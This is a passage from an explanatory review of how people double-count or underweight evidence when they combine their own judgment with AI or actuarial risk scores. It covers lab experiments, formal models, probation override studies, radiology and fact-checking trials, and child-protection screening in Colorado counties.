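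Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's number can work out the rest. In one round, the container held 10 items and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since 10.5 is halfway between A's 12 and B's number, B's number must be 9. A participant who averages the four figures on the screen gets 9.88, because A's number then has a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

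The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann placed each participant on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.05 in the group with independent estimates and 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports. Most people, though, corrected either almost completely or hardly at all. The group with overlapping reports earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

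Tripling the payments made people take longer but left the median at 0.65. The mistake therefore doesn't seem to be a matter of laziness.

Correlation neglect made the answers too high when A's number was high and too low when it was low. Double-counting what a risk score already includes probably has a similar effect, making bad records look worse and clean records look better. Because these errors go in opposite directions, an agency that checked only its average estimate could miss the problem.

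Enke and Zimmermann then varied the task to find out what people were struggling with. With only two computers and one averaged report, the neglect disappeared, but this version was very easy because the report was itself the correct answer. When they kept the two computers but showed more reports based on them, neglect rose by 0.34 on the scale, although the arithmetic was no harder. Neglect fell by 0.25 when participants switched between rounds with independent and overlapping reports, so that they had to pay attention to the difference. A written hint to think carefully about what the reports were based on had a similar effect. They conclude that people can do the arithmetic, but often don't notice the overlap or think through what it implies.

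A factor list could therefore help by drawing attention to the overlap, or hurt by adding ten more messages to the screen. But the participants were better prepared than caseworkers are, because they had to pass a quiz on exactly how the reports overlapped before they could start. Their task was also much easier, since they only had to undo an average of two numbers, not take one fact out of a score based on several hundred.

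### When overlap makes a score harmful

Two mathematical models from 2026, by largely the same researchers, show when someone who neglects correlation would be better off without the AI's advice. Both represent evidence as separate clues, each known to the user, the AI or both. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. If a risk model uses ten equally informative facts and the user knows six of them, λ is 0.6.

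In the first model, by Amin and colleagues, the user estimates a quantity and the cost is the squared error. The quality of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* that of the user's own information and *a* that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

user alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)

user with the AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

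The first term in the second formula is the error the user would have if all the AI's clues were new. The second term is the error added by overlap. If λ is above ½, meaning the AI repeats more than it adds, the overlap adds more error than the AI's clues remove until the AI's precision reaches (2λ − 1)(*p* + *h*).

For example, suppose *p* and *h* are both 1 and λ is 0.6. An AI with a precision below 0.4 makes the user do worse. If its precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2, the user with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better alone than the user does with it, because the user double-counts. A user who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it.

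The harm is limited, however. The formula implies that the worst possible AI repeats only what the user knows, and its precision is a third of *p* + *h*. That AI raises the expected squared error by only 12.5 percent. Double-counting can also lose much of the benefit of a good AI. If the AI in the example is as precise as the user, seeing its advice still helps, but double-counting reduces the possible improvement by 40 percent.

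The second model, from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is closer to risk scores because the outcome is yes or no and the evidence adds up in log-odds. It also allows for users who discount the AI's advice. A user who completely ignores overlap multiplies the AI's evidence by a number that measures her trust, where 1 is full trust, and adds the result to her own evidence.

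In this model, a weak AI harms such a user if the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. The limit is ½ with full trust, as in the first model, and ¾ with trust of 0.5, because a user who half ignores the advice double-counts only half as much. Kong and colleagues point out that distrust can therefore protect people from a weak, repetitive AI, though it also leads them to make less use of good advice.

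The table applies their formulas to a user who is right 76 percent of the time when working alone, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Advice makes the user worse if the AI's own accuracy is | AI alone beats user with AI if its own accuracy is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (never) | above 82% |
| 0.7 | below 67% | above 79% |
| 0.9 | below 74% | above 77% |

A stronger AI can do more harm than a weaker one. With an overlap of 0.9, the user's accuracy falls from 76.0 to 75.1 percent as the AI's own accuracy rises from chance (50 percent) to 65 percent. Each improvement in this range gives the user more evidence to count twice and too little new evidence to compensate. Beyond 65 percent, improvements help. So improving the AI does harm only if the overlap exceeds the limit and the AI is still much weaker than its user.

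These figures assume that both outcomes are equally likely, which isn't true of removals. Kong and colleagues prove that the harmful range is at least as wide when one outcome is more common. Accuracy also understates the harm. Estimates of 73 and 89 percent both count as a "yes", so the mistake with the invented family wouldn't affect accuracy.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from an earlier experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with one of two now-old chatbots, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The chatbots raised accuracy from 61 to 82 percent. Workers gave the chatbots' evidence only about 29 percent of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, advice could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Workers lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good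 advice. The data rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but the overlap was too small to show how well workers allowed for it.

Caseworkers in Larimer County, by contrast, could look up nearly everything the model used. The overlap would therefore be close to 1 for a worker who read the whole file, and lower for one who had only a few minutes to read.

### How to measure double-counting

The basic test is to hold the score fixed and see whether people's estimates still change with a feature that the score includes. Suppose a researcher pairs the invented family with another that has only one earlier referral but is worse in other respects, so that both score 53 percent. Both cases come with the same call from a neighbor. The table below uses the workers described earlier.

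| Approach | Three earlier referrals | One earlier referral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 73% |
| Double-counting | 89% | 75% |
| Averaging | 49% | 37% |

A worker who combines the evidence correctly gives both families the same estimate. The double-counting worker gives them different estimates, but so does the averaging worker, even though she gives the referrals the right weight overall. A difference between the two estimates therefore shows only that the worker used the referrals separately from the score.

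To tell the two mistakes apart, the researcher also has to vary the score while keeping the referrals the same. Suppose the score rises by 1 in log-odds because of facts the worker has not considered herself. The double-counting worker's estimate rises by 1, and the averaging worker's rises by ½. These are the weights they give the score. Adding the weight each worker gives the referrals directly shows how much the referrals count in total, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for the double-counting worker and ½ + ½ = 1 for the averaging worker.

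Yes-or-no decisions contain much less information than estimates. If both workers consider the same facts, they rank families in the same order, because one adds two bodies of evidence and the other averages them. An agency that investigates the 50 highest-ranked families would pick the same ones whichever worker ranked them. The mistakes lead to different decisions only if the agency uses a fixed cutoff, such as 80 percent. A study that records who was investigated, but not how likely the workers thought a removal was, may not show which mistake they made.

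Double-counting is also hard to detect in records from real cases. Families with many earlier referrals may also be the subject of more alarming new calls, and a dataset may not record how alarming a call was. Workers would then have a good reason to give these families higher estimates than families with the same score but fewer referrals. An experimenter can avoid this problem by attaching the same call to both kinds of family.

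Double-counting can also be detected in other ways. Enke and Zimmermann gave two groups the same information in different forms, so any difference between their answers had to come from the form. Kong and colleagues propose pairing the same people with two AI systems that overlap with their knowledge to different degrees. People who neglect the overlap will give both systems the same weight, instead of giving less to the one that repeats more of what they know. This method requires people's judgments with and without the AI, the AI's predictions and the true outcomes.

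### When using a factor again is not a mistake

Even a carefully designed test shows only that people use a factor again, and sometimes they are right to. The simplest reason is that the model gives the factor too little weight. The invented model adds 0.5 for each earlier referral. If the right figure were 0.7, the three referrals should have contributed about 1.5 instead of 1.1, and the correct estimate after the call would be 81 percent instead of 73. A worker who raised the estimate from 73 to 81 percent because of the referrals would be correcting the model. If the worker went on to 89 percent, only the rise above 81 would be double-counting. Some underweighting is quite likely in models built with LASSO, because the method shrinks the weights it keeps.

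Researchers can check for this by comparing outcomes among families with the same score. If those with three referrals have more removals than those with one, the model underweights referrals, and workers should adjust for that. But the workers' own decisions affect these outcomes. If they investigate families with long records more often, they may also find more reasons to remove children from them, and the model will then appear to underweight the record.

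A factor can also affect a decision for reasons other than risk. Suppose two families both score 53 percent and the agency has one place in a home-visiting program. One family has been through three investigations and turned down help each time, while the other has a new baby and has never been offered any. A worker might reasonably choose the second family without thinking its risk is any higher. Asking people for a probability as well as a decision helps show whether a factor changed their estimate of risk or only their decision.

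#### Youth, risk and blame

In criminal sentencing, youth can count both for and against a defendant, because young people are more likely to reoffend but courts often consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, examined how much age affects scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that US courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. They analyzed 4,020 scores from Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in the tool's score for violent reoffending, while current charges and criminal history together explained about 20 percent. They couldn't include some of the tool's inputs, such as employment, so part of the effect of age may work through those.

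Stevenson and Slobogin describe two invented defendants who could plausibly get the same score. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession. He has another such charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. James's score is high mostly because of his age, and Carl's mostly because of his record.

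A judge concerned only with preventing crime would have no reason to treat them differently. But many US courts also consider how much a defendant is to blame, and a judge in one of them could reasonably decide that James is less to blame because he is young, and give him a shorter sentence than his score suggests. This isn't double-counting, even though it uses his age twice, because the score uses age to estimate his risk and the judge uses it to assess his blame.

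Stevenson and Slobogin worry that the judge might not do this. A label like "high risk of violence" can sound like a judgment of character. A judge who doesn't know how much of James's score comes from his age might take the label as a sign that he is a bad person and punish him more severely. His youth would then increase his blame when it ought to reduce it. They compare this to a Florida case in which a trial court accepted that a murderer's mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because of the crime's brutality. The state's supreme court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the brutality.

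Criminal history is harder to interpret because it raises both risk and blame. If Carl's robbery conviction leads a judge to give him a longer sentence than his score suggests, the sentence alone doesn't show whether she counted the conviction twice as a sign of danger or thought that repeat offenders deserve more punishment.

Stevenson and Slobogin propose telling judges the three factors that most influenced each defendant's score. They think listing the score's inputs would not be enough, because a judge could dismiss age as just one factor among many. Their proposal is essentially a short factor list, but its purpose is almost the opposite of preventing double-counting. They want the judge to notice James's age and take it into account again, this time in his favor. A study that treated every adjustment for a listed factor as an error would count the response they want as an error.

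Some judges may already reason this way. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from risk-based sentencing recommendations in patterns that suggested they had other goals. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk.

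## Evidence that people reuse what the score already contains

US federal probation officers fill in their risk instrument by hand, so they know which facts go into the score. If they still adjust the score for those facts, it is not because they are unaware that the score includes them. Records of their overrides cover hundreds of thousands of real cases, but only partly show why officers changed the score.

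### Officers who fill in the score themselves

The instrument is the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which estimates whether someone on probation or supervised release will reoffend. An officer scores 15 items on matters such as criminal history, employment, substance abuse and social networks. The total, between 0 and 18, places the person in one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high.

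The officer can then override the level with a supervisor's approval. Court policy provides for overrides for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offenses but also those with severe mental illness or a pattern of violence. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people whom officers assessed between 2012 and 2017 in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. Officers overrode the risk level in 10.6 percent of cases, and about 99 percent of those overrides raised it. The table uses AUC to show how well the original and adjusted levels ranked these people by whether police rearrested them within two years, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

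| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offense policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Ontario uses a different instrument, the LSI-OR, with similar results. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied the records of 40,539 people there. Assessors overrode the risk level in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of the overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

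The pattern is common but not universal. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio that Cohen and colleagues review, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. In a Canadian study they also describe, most overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy fell there too.

The officers' written reasons are the most direct sign of what Cohen and colleagues call "double-counting". Over half of all the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history and failure to comply with supervision. Substance abuse was the most common reason, appearing in a quarter of the discretionary overrides that the researchers could classify.

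MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* calls double-counting "double dipping". MHS publishes the LS/CMI, an instrument related to Ontario's. In the document's example, an assessor thinks the mental-health section understates a client's problems, raises the overall risk level because of them, and so counts that section twice.

This example could also be a legitimate correction. A form reduces an addiction to a few points, while the officer may know that the person uses several drugs and has refused treatment. Officers' notes often contained such detail, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers thought the PCRA gave these problems too little weight. The reason "substance abuse" looks the same on paper whether the officer was correcting the score or double-counting, so only the outcomes can show whether officers knew something that the score left out.

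### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

The large drop for sex offenses is weak evidence of how officers reason. They moved 93 percent of this group to the highest level. When nearly everyone has the same level, it can't rank them by risk, so its AUC has to be close to 0.5 whatever the officers believed about each person.

The smaller drop for discretionary overrides is more informative, but AUC is a poor measure of exaggeration. If officers had raised everyone in the group by exactly one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same, even if every new level was too high.

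A better test is to compare people who started at the same risk level. If officers raise some people's levels because of private information about danger, those people should later have more arrests than the rest. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study of the same system by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, makes this comparison for 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. The table gives the share of people arrested within a year.

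| Original level | No override | Raised to low/moderate | Raised to moderate | Raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | | | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | | | |

Low-risk people whom officers moved to the highest level had an arrest rate of 4.2 percent, almost the same as other low-risk people and far below the 32 percent of those who scored high. Most of that group were moved because of sex-offense policy. But about 70 percent of the moves from low to low/moderate were discretionary, and those people did not have more arrests either. The officers' changes added almost nothing to the prediction, as we would expect if they were double-counting.

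Good supervision would also produce these arrest figures. Officers made 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had moved to the highest level, compared with 1.1 for low-risk people without overrides. Those with overrides were also five times as likely to get treatment paid for by the probation office. If the extra attention prevented crimes, some of the overrides may have been right, and the arrest figures would not show it. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels, but the two rates had to match because they cover the same people.

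The direction of the overrides suggests that much of the overriding was not double-counting. Counting a clean record twice makes a person seem less risky, so double-counting should have led officers to lower some levels. They hardly ever did, even for people at the middle levels. Discretionary overrides were also most common among low-risk people, who have the fewest risk factors to count twice. The rate was 4.3 percent for them, compared with 1.9 percent at the moderate level.

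Caution explains both patterns more easily. An officer is more likely to face consequences for supervising a future murderer too lightly than for supervising a harmless person too closely. Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015), a short research review, concludes that decisions that depart from risk scores tend to be more conservative and less predictive. It cites a proposed standard that half of overrides should raise the risk level and half should lower it.

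Officers may also use an override to change how they manage someone, even when they agree with the assessed risk. Frechette and Lussier (2023) reach this conclusion in *Betting Against the Odds*, using the records of 15,744 people in Quebec. According to MHS, the group most likely to have its level raised there was low-risk people convicted of violent or sexual crimes who had a hostile or controlling attitude. An assessor might accept that a new crime is unlikely but still want close supervision because such a crime would be serious. Some US officers said they used overrides because of the extra work of electronic monitoring or collecting fines.

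These studies are good evidence that overrides rarely improve predictions. They can't show how much of the problem is double-counting, because nobody asked the officers to estimate the chance of a new arrest both with and without the score.

### Radiologists and an AI that sees the same X-ray

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, most recently revised in August 2026, did collect such estimates. Radiologists gave probabilities for possible findings on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes and lab results), both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists this in the instructions. The X-ray was therefore information shared by the radiologists and the AI, while the clinical history was private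 to the radiologists.

A panel of five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for accuracy. Seeing the clinical history brought participants' estimates 4 percent closer to the panel's. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's. On average, the predictions did not change accuracy, because they improved it when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

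Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm on its own. To find out whether the radiologists were ignoring the overlap, Agarwal and colleagues needed estimates from the same person for the same patient with and without the AI. They got them from 68 of the 227 radiologists. One group read each case four times, at least two weeks apart, and the other read each case without the AI and then again with it. The researchers then fitted this formula:

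log-odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without the AI)

The researchers measured the AI's evidence in two ways. "New evidence" is how much the AI's prediction should change the estimate of someone who has already read the X-ray, and "stand-alone" evidence is how much it should change the estimate of someone who knows only how common the finding is. Radiologists who allow for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading should respond to the new evidence, while those who treat the AI as an independent second opinion will respond to the stand-alone evidence.

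The stand-alone version fitted the radiologists' answers far better than the alternatives that allowed for overlap, with a misfit statistic of 3 compared with about 30. The estimated weights were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would respond to the new evidence and have a weight of 1 for both.

An invented case shows how this does harm. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist reads one X-ray and estimates 40 percent. The AI uses everything the radiologist noticed, plus one reassuring detail, and correctly estimates 30 percent. But 30 percent is three times the usual rate, an increase of 1.35 in log-odds, so on its own it looks like a warning. The radiologist's own 40 percent is −0.41 in log-odds. The formula gives 0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−0.41), or about 0, so the radiologist raises the estimate to 50 percent when the AI's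 prediction should have lowered it to 30.

The radiologists' actual answers show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they gave higher probabilities on average when they saw it than when they didn't, although using it correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also found that when the stand-alone and new evidence pointed in opposite directions, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 4 percentage points, whereas using it correctly would have reduced the error by 8.5. The average error across the experiment was 22 points.

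The weights also show how much the radiologists double-counted. If the evidence consists of separate clues, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, a clue that both the radiologist and the AI picked up gets a total weight of 0.88 + 0.26 = 1.14, and a clue that only the AI picked up gets 0.26. On this reading, the radiologists gave shared evidence only 14 percent too much weight, whereas full double-counting would have given it a weight of 2. They also ignored about three-quarters of what the AI could have added.

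Caution is a less likely explanation here than for probation officers. A radiologist afraid of missing something might report the higher of the two probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rule and found that it fitted the data worse, partly because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The evidence for double-counting is still indirect. The researchers did not vary how much the AI's information overlapped with the radiologists'. They inferred that the radiologists neglected the overlap because a formula that ignored it fitted best. The formulas they compared either ignored the overlap completely or allowed for it fully, so the radiologists may have partly allowed for it. The researchers also had not included the fitted formulas in the plan they registered in advance.

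### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Two of the same economists later ran an experiment that points to a different mistake. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid online participants to judge accurately whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements it rated at 70 percent were true.

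In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by following the AI. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but worse when it was confident, with a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent.

People can give advice too little weight because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. The participants' answers suggest overconfidence, since 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how people combined their own evidence with the AI's. They calculated that correcting the overconfidence alone would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI alone would raise it by 0.1.

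The second stage tested several ways of dividing the work among 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who don't see the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

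Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people its probability for every statement. For the remaining statements, showing people the probability made almost no difference, because the AI was uncertain and its probability gave them little information.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also used their results to predict accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. They predict 86.4 percent for the AI alone, 83.0 percent for people who see its probabilities, and 86.7 percent for the best division of work between people and the AI. As the AI improves, underusing it therefore loses more accuracy, and people have less to add.

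### Why the two experiments differ

Both groups gave the AI too little influence compared with their own judgment, but for different reasons. The table compares the weights from fitting the same type of formula to both groups. A weight of 1 is correct if the person's evidence and the AI's are independent.

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 |
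| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The radiologists gave their own judgment roughly the right weight and largely discounted the AI. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly its full weight but gave too much weight to their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments also differed in task and AI system.

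The fact-checkers had very little opportunity to double-count. Their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones), probably because many participants searched the web, while GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training. Treating the two sources as independent was therefore close to correct. The radiologists and their AI were looking at the same image, so the same assumption led to mistakes. The two results are compatible because ignoring the overlap does very little harm in the fact-checking task.

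Overconfidence can also look like double-counting. Suppose a caseworker gives her own reading of a family's file a weight of 1.6, as the fact-checkers did with their evidence, when the correct weight is 1. She also gives the risk score a weight of 0.8. The three earlier referrals are in both, so they get a total weight of 2.4. She would have given them 0.6 too much weight even without the score, and telling her that the model already uses them would not correct that part of the excess. A researcher who saw only her final estimates might attribute all of it to double-counting. To separate the two mistakes, a study needs people's estimates both with and without the score.

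The radiology experiment comes closest to isolating double-counting because it has both sets of estimates and substantial overlap. The override studies lack the estimates, and the fact-checking experiment has little overlap. But the radiologists saw only the AI's probability for each finding, not which features of the X-ray had produced it. Their mistakes show that knowing the AI's source of information was not enough to prevent double-counting. The experiment did not test whether a list of factors would have helped.

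## Telling users which inputs the model has

The instructions for radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment included a one-item input list, a statement that the AI used only the X-ray. Longer input lists are the simplest remedy for double-counting. An agency can print one on the screen or teach it in training without calculating how much each input contributed to the score.

The radiologists made mistakes even after reading a sentence about what the AI had seen, so such a sentence isn't always enough. It may still have helped, but all of them read the same instructions, so the experiment couldn't test how they would have done without it. The sentence was also hard to apply, because a radiologist who knows that the AI has seen the same image still can't tell which shadows it picked up. An input list is probably easier to use when the facts are separate items, such as a price or a number of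 referrals.

### Forecasting demand with an algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested input lists in sales forecasting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. Participants sometimes had valuable private information about a product.

The researchers expected people to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights for every product, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. An invented example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose an algorithm predicts from past sales that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, and that this is the correct prediction from those sales. From the same figures, the manager would have guessed 80 for each. She also knows that a nearby school is about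 to order 60 extra units of the second product.

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 80 | 140 |
| Halfway between the two | 90 | 120 |
| Best prediction | 100 | 160 |

The manager's prediction differs from the algorithm's by 10 units for the first product, where she has no reason to depart from it, and by only 20 for the second, where she should depart by 60. Trusting the algorithm more would improve her first prediction and worsen her second, and trusting it less would do the opposite. For example, if she gives it three-quarters of the weight, her predictions are 95 and 110, which is better for the first product and worse for the second.

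Experimenters can also use this pattern to recognize averaging. People who use private information well stay close to the algorithm's prediction when they have none and move far from it when they have a lot, while people who average give the algorithm the same weight in both situations. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a bias toward constant weights, which increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

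In the second experiment, people were told which features the algorithm used but not how it combined them, an approach called feature transparency. They became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. That would more than cancel a 20 percent rise in error, but cancelling a 61 percent rise would take a 38 percent fall. Asking people to use only their private information when adjusting a prediction worked even better.

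### Averaging or double-counting?

These experiments are about averaging, and double-counting would produce different errors. Suppose a typical product in the shop sells 70 units, so the manager's guess of 80 means she thinks the past sales are worth an extra 10. If she double-counted, she would add that 10 to the algorithm's 100 and predict 110 for the first product and 170 for the second. Both predictions are too high, whereas averaging makes both too low.

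The 25 percent improvement is therefore only indirect evidence that input lists reduce double-counting. The same information could correct both mistakes, because a manager who knows that the algorithm has the past sales has no reason to move above or below 100 for the first product. The double-counting manager arguably has less to change, since she already adds the full 60 for the school's order and only has to leave out the 10. But many participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment ignored the overlap between their sources even after passing a quiz on how those sources overlapped.

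The second experiment eases one worry about input lists. People might leave out what the algorithm already has but keep averaging, like the child-protection worker who dropped the three referrals, and end up further from the truth. Error fell in the experiment, so most people can't have responded this way.

It is less clear how well the result applies to child protection, where a worker has to remember a far longer list of inputs and no two reports from callers are alike. She also rarely learns whether her estimate was right.

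### A score without reasons in Larimer County

Workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills were in roughly this position, since they knew the model's inputs but not the reasons for a particular score. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists two types of input: statewide child-welfare data, such as past referrals, and public-benefits data, such as food assistance. Teams also received a chart of how often children with each score had been removed from home in the past.

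The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills assigned households at random, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five. A team first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member then looked up the family in the tool, which showed scores for households in one group but not the other. The team discussed the family until it reached a unanimous decision. Workers could ignore the tool, but they wrote down the scores in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see them.

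The outcomes came from hospital records across the state. Children in the control group had an average of 0.17 injury admissions, and access to the score reduced this by about 0.03, which is the 21 percent fall. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time (*p* = 0.068). An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but had not decided how to combine them.

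Other results suggest that the benefit came from better choices about whom to investigate. The teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the score. But when they had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent when the teams did not have the score. The investigators themselves did not have the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries just by looking harder.

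None of this shows that knowing the inputs helped. The trial compared families with a score to families without one, and the same workers, with the same training, handled both groups. Every team that saw scores had learned what went into them. To isolate the effect of an input list, a trial would need to give all workers the score and tell only some of them what the model uses.

Grimon and Mills do think this knowledge mattered. They say workers integrated the predictions well because they were clear about the inputs and had information of their own. The agency had deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, including the family's history but not the current allegation. This was partly for practical reasons, but it also reminded workers that their own judgment was necessary. This boundary is easy to remember even though the model has several hundred features, and supervisors could still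 state it correctly at the end of the trial.

#### Did workers count the history twice?

Workers investigated about the same share of families at every score, and access to the tool hardly changed this. If the score had led them to count family history twice, they would probably have investigated more high-scoring families, since most of the model's predictive power comes from family history. Access did make a difference for Black children with below-median scores, whom teams investigated far less often when they could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children.

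The absence of extra investigations is weak evidence against double-counting. The agency had limited staff, and state law determined the decision in some cases regardless of the score. Teams may also have raised their risk estimates for families with long histories but seen no point in another investigation, since 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been through one in the previous year.

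Better evidence comes from children who all had the top score of 20. When teams didn't have the tool, the children they decided not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1 (*p* = 0.070 for the difference). Because these children all had the same score, the teams must have used something else to choose between them, such as the content of the new allegation. This supports the view that the score freed workers to concentrate on what the model lacked. It doesn't show how they treated the history when they estimated the risk, because nobody asked them for estimates.

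#### What the discussion notes show

Grimon and Mills also checked whether access to the score changed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. Software that sorted the notes into 131 topics predicted which teams had access slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, so the discussions changed, but only slightly.

The researchers then counted two groups of words. The share of discussions that mentioned family structure, with words such as "sibling" or "custody", was 4.1 percentage points higher when the score was available (*p* = 0.059). The share that included words about time was 4.3 points higher (*p* = 0.039). Grimon and Mills interpret this as a shift toward information that complements the model, especially changes in a family's circumstances.

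The word counts could support a less favorable interpretation. The time words include "prior", "previous" and "history", which describe the records that the model summarizes, as well as "new", "current" and "immediate", which fit the idea that workers concentrated on the new report. A team that spent more time going over old referrals would also use more time words, and going over old referrals with the score in view is how double-counting starts. The family words are ambiguous too. The tool shows a separate score for each child, so a note-taker may well write "older child" or "siblings" just to record whose score is whose.

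Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever the number, drew workers' attention to family history. They have some evidence that the number mattered, since the notes and some of the decisions changed in different ways at different scores. The score was also temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, and these children did no better than the control group, so being told to check a score was evidently not enough to improve outcomes.

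Grimon and Mills found that nearly all of the reduction in harm was among difficult cases. This held for each of their three measures of difficulty: signs of uncertainty in the notes, such as "unclear" or a question mark; discussions of 15 minutes or more; and a recent hospital visit. One likely reason is that the score spared teams from piecing together a long history and left them more time for the allegation. A summary could have this effect even if workers had only a vague idea of what went into it.

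### Disagreement with the score in Douglas County

Nearby Douglas County shows what can happen when workers have a vague idea of the inputs. Its tool came from the same developers, the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology. Before the tool went into use, the Centre scored past referrals. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) reports that staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and investigated many of the lowest-scoring ones.

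Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, in which teams discussed 207 referrals. Only some of the teams had access to the score. Discussions averaged 12 minutes, with about three spent on the family's past contact with child protection and the courts. Larimer teams looked at the score before they deliberated, but Douglas teams with access looked at it only after a first discussion, so they had already used the family's history to form an opinion.

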